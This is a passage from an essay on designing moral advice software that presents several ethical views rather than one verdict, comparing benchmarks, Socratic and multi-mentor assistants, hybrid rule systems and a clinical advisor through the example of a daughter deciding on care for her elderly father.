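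Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the Overton window models cover. They recruited about 1,200 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of sixty questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. They counted an answer as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

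A model's score is the average share of viewpoints that its answers cover. The gun control question produced six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants supported stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position. An answer that covered only these two viewpoints would score two out of six, or 0.33. If the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the same answer would score about 0.66.

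The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged a score of 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it, the score rose only to 0.69.

The score measures only whether people feel represented. Someone with firm opinions might give 3 to an answer that described her view fairly alongside four others, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the answer left a view out. Even a high score doesn't show that the views in an answer are defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests of coverage also need a check on validity, and that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them.

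A longer list of opinions does not always contain more viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints when tested on its set of tasks for measuring how they handle several perspectives. A model that makes this mistake could offer the daughter five opinions about care homes that express only two distinct viewpoints.

Developers have tried different ways to widen the range of perspectives a model presents. Modular Pluralism (2024) combines a main model with smaller models that represent particular communities, and uses another model to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself. Both still require someone to decide which perspectives to include.

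Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a model presents a weak view as equal to a strong one. They suggest that the model could report how much support or certainty each answer has. This seems right for factual claims, but popularity would be a doubtful guide for the daughter, since the families who chose a care home may have had fathers who wanted to go.

### Questions instead of recommendations

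Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 that the software should not recommend anything. According to Liu and colleagues, Lara and Deckers object that a user of Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is too passive. She only has to decide whether to take the advice, and doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values. Her judgement may then weaken from lack of practice, which Liu and colleagues call moral deskilling.

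Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead. It might ask the daughter what she means by safety, what her father has said he would accept, and whether she would find her argument for the care home convincing if her brother made it. The software raises questions and objections, while she does the reasoning and reaches her own conclusion.

Liu and colleagues think a Socratic assistant fits virtue ethics better than an advisor does, because virtue ethicists value practical wisdom, which people acquire by making judgements themselves. An advisor is also always available, whereas a good human mentor knows when to step back. They add that, for a Kantian, someone who relies on the advisor doesn't govern herself even if she chose its criteria, because an outside expert is applying a "noisy snapshot" of her values. A Socratic assistant largely avoids this objection, but it is just as available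 as an advisor, so a user could come to depend on its questions too.

Questions can also steer the daughter toward one option. "How would you feel if he fell again?" and "How would you feel if he never saw his garden again?" are both fair, but an assistant that asked only the first would favour the care home. Some things are also better stated directly. If the software can determine that no change beats occasional visits on every value, leading the daughter to that conclusion one question at a time wastes her time.

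In a 2023 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels propose keeping the dialogue but replacing the single partner with several AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. A Confucian mentor might begin with what a child owes a parent, while a Stoic one might ask which of the daughter's worries concern things she can control. The same software could also serve as a steerable model, but a user would then steer it to hear from her own outlook rather than from others.

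With separate mentors, the daughter knows which outlook each argument comes from and can see where the mentors disagree. But if she consults only the mentor whose answer she can predict, she is like Sartre's student choosing a priest. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a steerable model can reduce a varied group of people to a stereotype if its designer defines a perspective too broadly. The same could happen with a Confucian mentor, since Confucians disagree with one another.

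### Letting the available facts choose the rule

Song and Yeung's *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes a machine that decides for itself but contains several moral theories, none of which outranks the others. A machine-learning component estimates the facts, such as how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. Explicit rules then determine the right action. A rule becomes active only if all the information it needs is available or easy to obtain and calculate.

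Maximising expected utility requires a probability and a numerical value for every outcome, so Song and Yeung expect this rule to be active less often than simpler ones. A rule against moving a competent adult by force requires only two facts, that the father is competent and that he refuses. A satisficing rule that accepts only options scoring at least 3 on every value requires the daughter's scores. If both of these rules are active, the remaining options are no change and the live-in carer, and the machine cannot use either rule to choose between them.

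Active rules can also conflict outright. Song and Yeung admit this, but think it will happen less often than people fear because the more moderate theories usually agree. A greater weakness is that the easiest information to obtain may not be the most important. If the software has the care home's exact fees but can barely estimate how lonely the father would be there, it will activate rules that ignore loneliness.

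One advantage of the design is that an engineer can trace which rule was active and which numbers it used, even if nobody knows exactly how the machine-learning component arrived at its estimates.

### A universal threshold with local weights

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects that designs such as Song and Yeung's reduce to monism because they apply one moral perspective to each decision. Song and Yeung allow several rules to be active at once, so the objection isn't quite fair to them, but they don't say how to combine rules that conflict.

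Yaacov's own framework is still a concept. It allows for several considerations bearing on a case and several morally acceptable decisions. A universal layer would exclude whatever falls below a moral threshold. The software would learn this threshold from philosophical works on ethics and from cases in which a respectable principle leads to something indefensible, such as when act utilitarianism permits killing one person for organs that would save five. A local layer would then learn how a community weighs the remaining considerations. For example, people in a safe city might put privacy before security, while people in a dangerous one might do the opposite.

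Once the software has recognised a moral problem, it would work through it in stages.

1. It maps who is involved and what is in conflict.
2. It looks for a way to remove the conflict. If one patient wants a breeze and another feels the cold, a robot nurse can place a quiet fan beside the first and leave the window shut. Otherwise it looks for a compromise, or for compensation that fully makes up for the loss.
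3. If that fails, it gathers more facts and arguments, weighs all the reasons and selects the action with the strongest support.
4. It records what the chosen action leaves owing, such as an apology.

The search for a new option is the best part of this approach because dominance tests, weights and votes all start from a list of options, and the daughter's list may be incomplete. The fourth stage also lets software apply Bernard Williams's point that a duty can still have force after another duty has overridden it.

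The third stage is less convincing. It selects a single action by weighing, but Yaacov does not say how the software should proceed when the weights are close or contested, which is the problem the daughter faces. He also uses credences to represent how much each consideration counts, although confidence in a value is different from its importance. And since he draws on Berlin's view that basic values have no common measure, he needs to explain what the weights measure.

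Advice of this kind can allow several answers and let communities weigh values differently, but it need not be relativist. A relativist thinks a community's acceptance can make a practice right, whereas in Yaacov's framework acceptance matters only among options that pass the threshold. A country may give merit priority over equality, but it may not discriminate against a religious minority, however many people want it to. The daughter's case doesn't require relativism either. If B and C are both defensible, they are defensible for anyone in her position, and D is worse than B whoever is asking.

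This reply depends on where Yaacov sets the threshold, and he does little to justify his choice. His framework avoids relativism by taking sides on some disputed questions. He would train the software only on works that reject relativism, which excludes relativism without refuting it. He would also exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, which puts strict deontology outside the permitted range.

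Yaacov wants language models to do all of this reasoning, which also raises a practical difficulty. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers when asked about questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when they had to act as judges. For example, they favoured watching sport on television, for convenience. A model that applies the threshold is acting as a judge, so it may reject options that it would have called reasonable if simply asked about them.

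### What a distribution over theories measures

Software can also avoid a single verdict by reporting how far different ethical theories apply. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, trained a classifier to read an account of a moral decision and identify the theory that best explains it. It assigns weights to fifteen theories, five each from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

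The researchers used 450 cases, thirty for each theory. They took cases from online forums and had a DeepSeek language model write more where they couldn't find enough. DeepSeek also scored how closely each case fitted the three broad schools. The researchers treated DeepSeek's scores as correct because they agreed with human annotators more closely than other models' scores did. They gave the classifier these scores along with the text and facts about the case.

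The classifier chose the labelled theory in 88.89 per cent of test cases. Guessing among fifteen theories would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, so it had learned to tell them apart. But the labels record which theory a case illustrates, not whether the person in it acted well, so even a classifier that scored 100 per cent couldn't determine whether the daughter should choose A or C.

The figure doesn't show that the classifier captures pluralism either, because the scoring still allows only one correct answer for each case, although that answer is now a theory rather than an action. If a case illustrated Kantian duties and individual rights equally well, the classifier would have to rank one of them first, and could be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

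The evidence for the design is also thin. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of ninety cases. If the set was that size, 80 answers were correct with DeepSeek's scores (88.89 per cent) and 77 without them (85.56 per cent), so the apparent benefit of those scores may come from three cases.

The classifier gave the leading theory a probability above 70 per cent in only about 15 per cent of cases. Aijaz and colleagues interpret low confidence as a sign that theories overlap, but a classifier with so few examples of each theory would probably have low confidence in some clear cases too. They also adjusted a setting that concentrates the probabilities. This reduced the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 1.66 to 0.61 without making the cases any less ambiguous.

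They suggest passing uncertain cases to people for further thought. That is a sensible precaution, but being unsure which theory explains a decision is different from being unsure what to do. For example, every theory might favour no change over occasional visits. A case could also clearly fit one theory and still leave the person with a hard choice.

### A clinical advisor

Liu and colleagues think a narrower advisor is more promising than one for moral life in general. They suggest one that would help doctors with ethical dilemmas, using the four principles that already dominate medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Hospitals hold large amounts of patient data, and trained clinical ethicists could help design the software. It might be most useful where doctors have no ethicist to consult.

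The four principles specify which considerations matter but not how much each counts. When a patient whose competence is in doubt refuses an obviously beneficial treatment, someone has to weigh autonomy against the patient's good. IBM's Watson had a single criterion, so it never had to weigh one against another. Liu and colleagues take its poor record as a caution and expect that an advisor with several principles would struggle to balance them. A doctor might therefore get more from software that listed the acceptable treatments and what each sacrificed than from software that always recommended a single treatment.

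The choice of training data raises a similar problem, because software that learned from past ethics consultations would give advice only as good as those decisions. Liu and colleagues compare such software to an advisor for police officers that learned how to treat Black citizens from the history of policing. They also expect doctors to show the usual biases when accepting or rejecting advice, and to lose skill if they rely on it too much. They note that the consensus on the four principles is mainly Western.

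A doctor with one minute to act can't use a list of defensible treatments. Yet Liu and colleagues expect the advisor to be especially helpful in emergencies, when doctors are short of information and time. Yaacov's framework might solve this by having a slow system reason through many cases in advance and training a faster model to reproduce its decisions. If the fast model handles only a narrow task, such as surgical triage, it has fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

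Plural advice can still be useful in an emergency if people prepare in advance. The people responsible can compare the defensible options while they have time and agree on one. The software can then give a single instruction without implying that the other options were wrong. Families can do the same. The daughter and her father could decide now what should happen if he falls at night.

Preparation helps less in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Yaacov's fast model also can't explain its decisions. The slow system is supposed to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision.

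The designs also differ in how much they leave to the person.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | A question | All the answers within the range | The user |
| Chosen perspective | A question and a perspective or policy | An answer from that perspective, or a report that the policy doesn't settle the case | The user, within a policy that she or a developer sets |
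| Matching a population | A question and a population | One answer, as often as that population would give it | The user, who sees none of the other answers |
| Socratic assistant | The user's own reasoning | Questions and objections | The user |
| Several mentors | The user's problem | Conflicting views from different traditions | The user |
| Pluralist hybrid model | Facts and a stock of moral rules | Whatever the active rules require | The software |
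| Normative Moral Pluralism | The case, a universal threshold and local weights | One action with reasons, and what it leaves owing | The software, or the person it advises |
| Clinical advisor | Patient data and four principles | A recommendation | The doctor |

### Committing to an option

Ruth Chang thinks that committing to one of several options that are on a par creates a new reason for it. On her view, the user's decision can add to the reasons for an option, so software that leaves the decision to the user has not necessarily failed.

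Chang applies this to AI in "Human in the Loop!", a chapter in David Edmonds's 2024 collection *AI Morality*. She argues that designers wrongly assume that one of two options must be better or that the two must be equally good, and so build machines that can't represent a hard choice. A machine should instead recognise when options are on a par and turn to a person to make the commitment. This differs from the usual role of a human in the loop, which is to catch the machine's mistakes, because in a hard choice there may be no mistake to catch.

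The proposal requires software that can tell a hard choice from an easy one. It could ask the daughter whether a ten-pound discount on the care home would settle the matter. If it wouldn't, the options may be on a par, or she may just not know which is better. Handing her the choice is reasonable either way, so the design is useful even to people who reject parity. It is less useful for software that moderates thousands of posts an hour and can't consult someone about each one.

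Commitment also fits an objection that Liu and colleagues take from existentialism. An advisor depends on people being able to state their principles before they act, whereas existentialists think that people create their principles by acting. On Chang's view, both could be partly true, since the reasons a person already has narrow her options and her commitment then adds to those reasons.

But the daughter can commit only herself, for example to paying for a carer or visiting the care home every day. She can't commit her father to living there, and if he is competent, that choice may be his.

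### A reply to the daughter

Software could combine several of these ideas by removing dominated options, explaining what each remaining option sacrifices, looking for missing facts and leaving the commitment to her. Its reply might read as follows.

> You can drop the occasional visits, because you scored them slightly worse than leaving things as they are on your father's safety, his freedom and the effect on the family. The scores don't rank the other three options. He would be safest in the care home, but he has refused to go, and if he can still make this decision himself, you may have no right to make it for him. Leaving things as they are gives him the most freedom and is easiest on the family, but a bad fall is much more likely. With a live-in carer he could stay at home and be fairly safe, but the family would be paying more than it can comfortably afford. Do you know how his falls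 happen? If he falls while getting out of bed, before a carer could reach him, a carer may make him hardly any safer, and you would do better to leave things as they are than to pay for one. It would help to ask his doctor about this before you decide. If a carer would prevent the falls, more facts may not settle the choice. Which option could you explain to your father, and still stand behind in a year if it had gone badly? What would you do for whoever is worse off because of it?

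The answer to the question about falls could rule out the carer. The carer (C) is better than no change (B) only in safety, where C scores 7 and B scores 3. If the carer would make the father no safer than he is now, C's safety score drops to 3 and B dominates it. The daughter would then have two options left, without having to decide how much safety is worth.

Even this reply steers her, because the choice of options and the way they are described influence the result. It mentions a "bad fall" but not lonely evenings in a care home, and it covers only the four options in her table, leaving out others such as moving in with her father or sharing a carer with a neighbour.

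A model may also adjust its range of options to suit the daughter. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed her belief. If the daughter opens by saying that her father belongs in a home, she may hear less about the alternatives. A designer could reduce this effect by having the software draw up its options before the daughter says which she favours.

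A neutral tone does not guarantee that an answer covers the full range of viewpoints, because an answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out what people disagree about. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that, in research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

A single recommendation also steers the daughter, but openly, so she knows there is something to resist. She may not notice that a list is missing an option. A list is therefore not automatically more respectful of her judgement, but it is if the software shows what it removed and why, and prompts her to add options. The reply explains why it removed the occasional visits, and she can check that reason against her own table. If she thinks visits would make her father safer than he is now, she can raise their safety score from 2 to 4, and no other option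 will dominate them.
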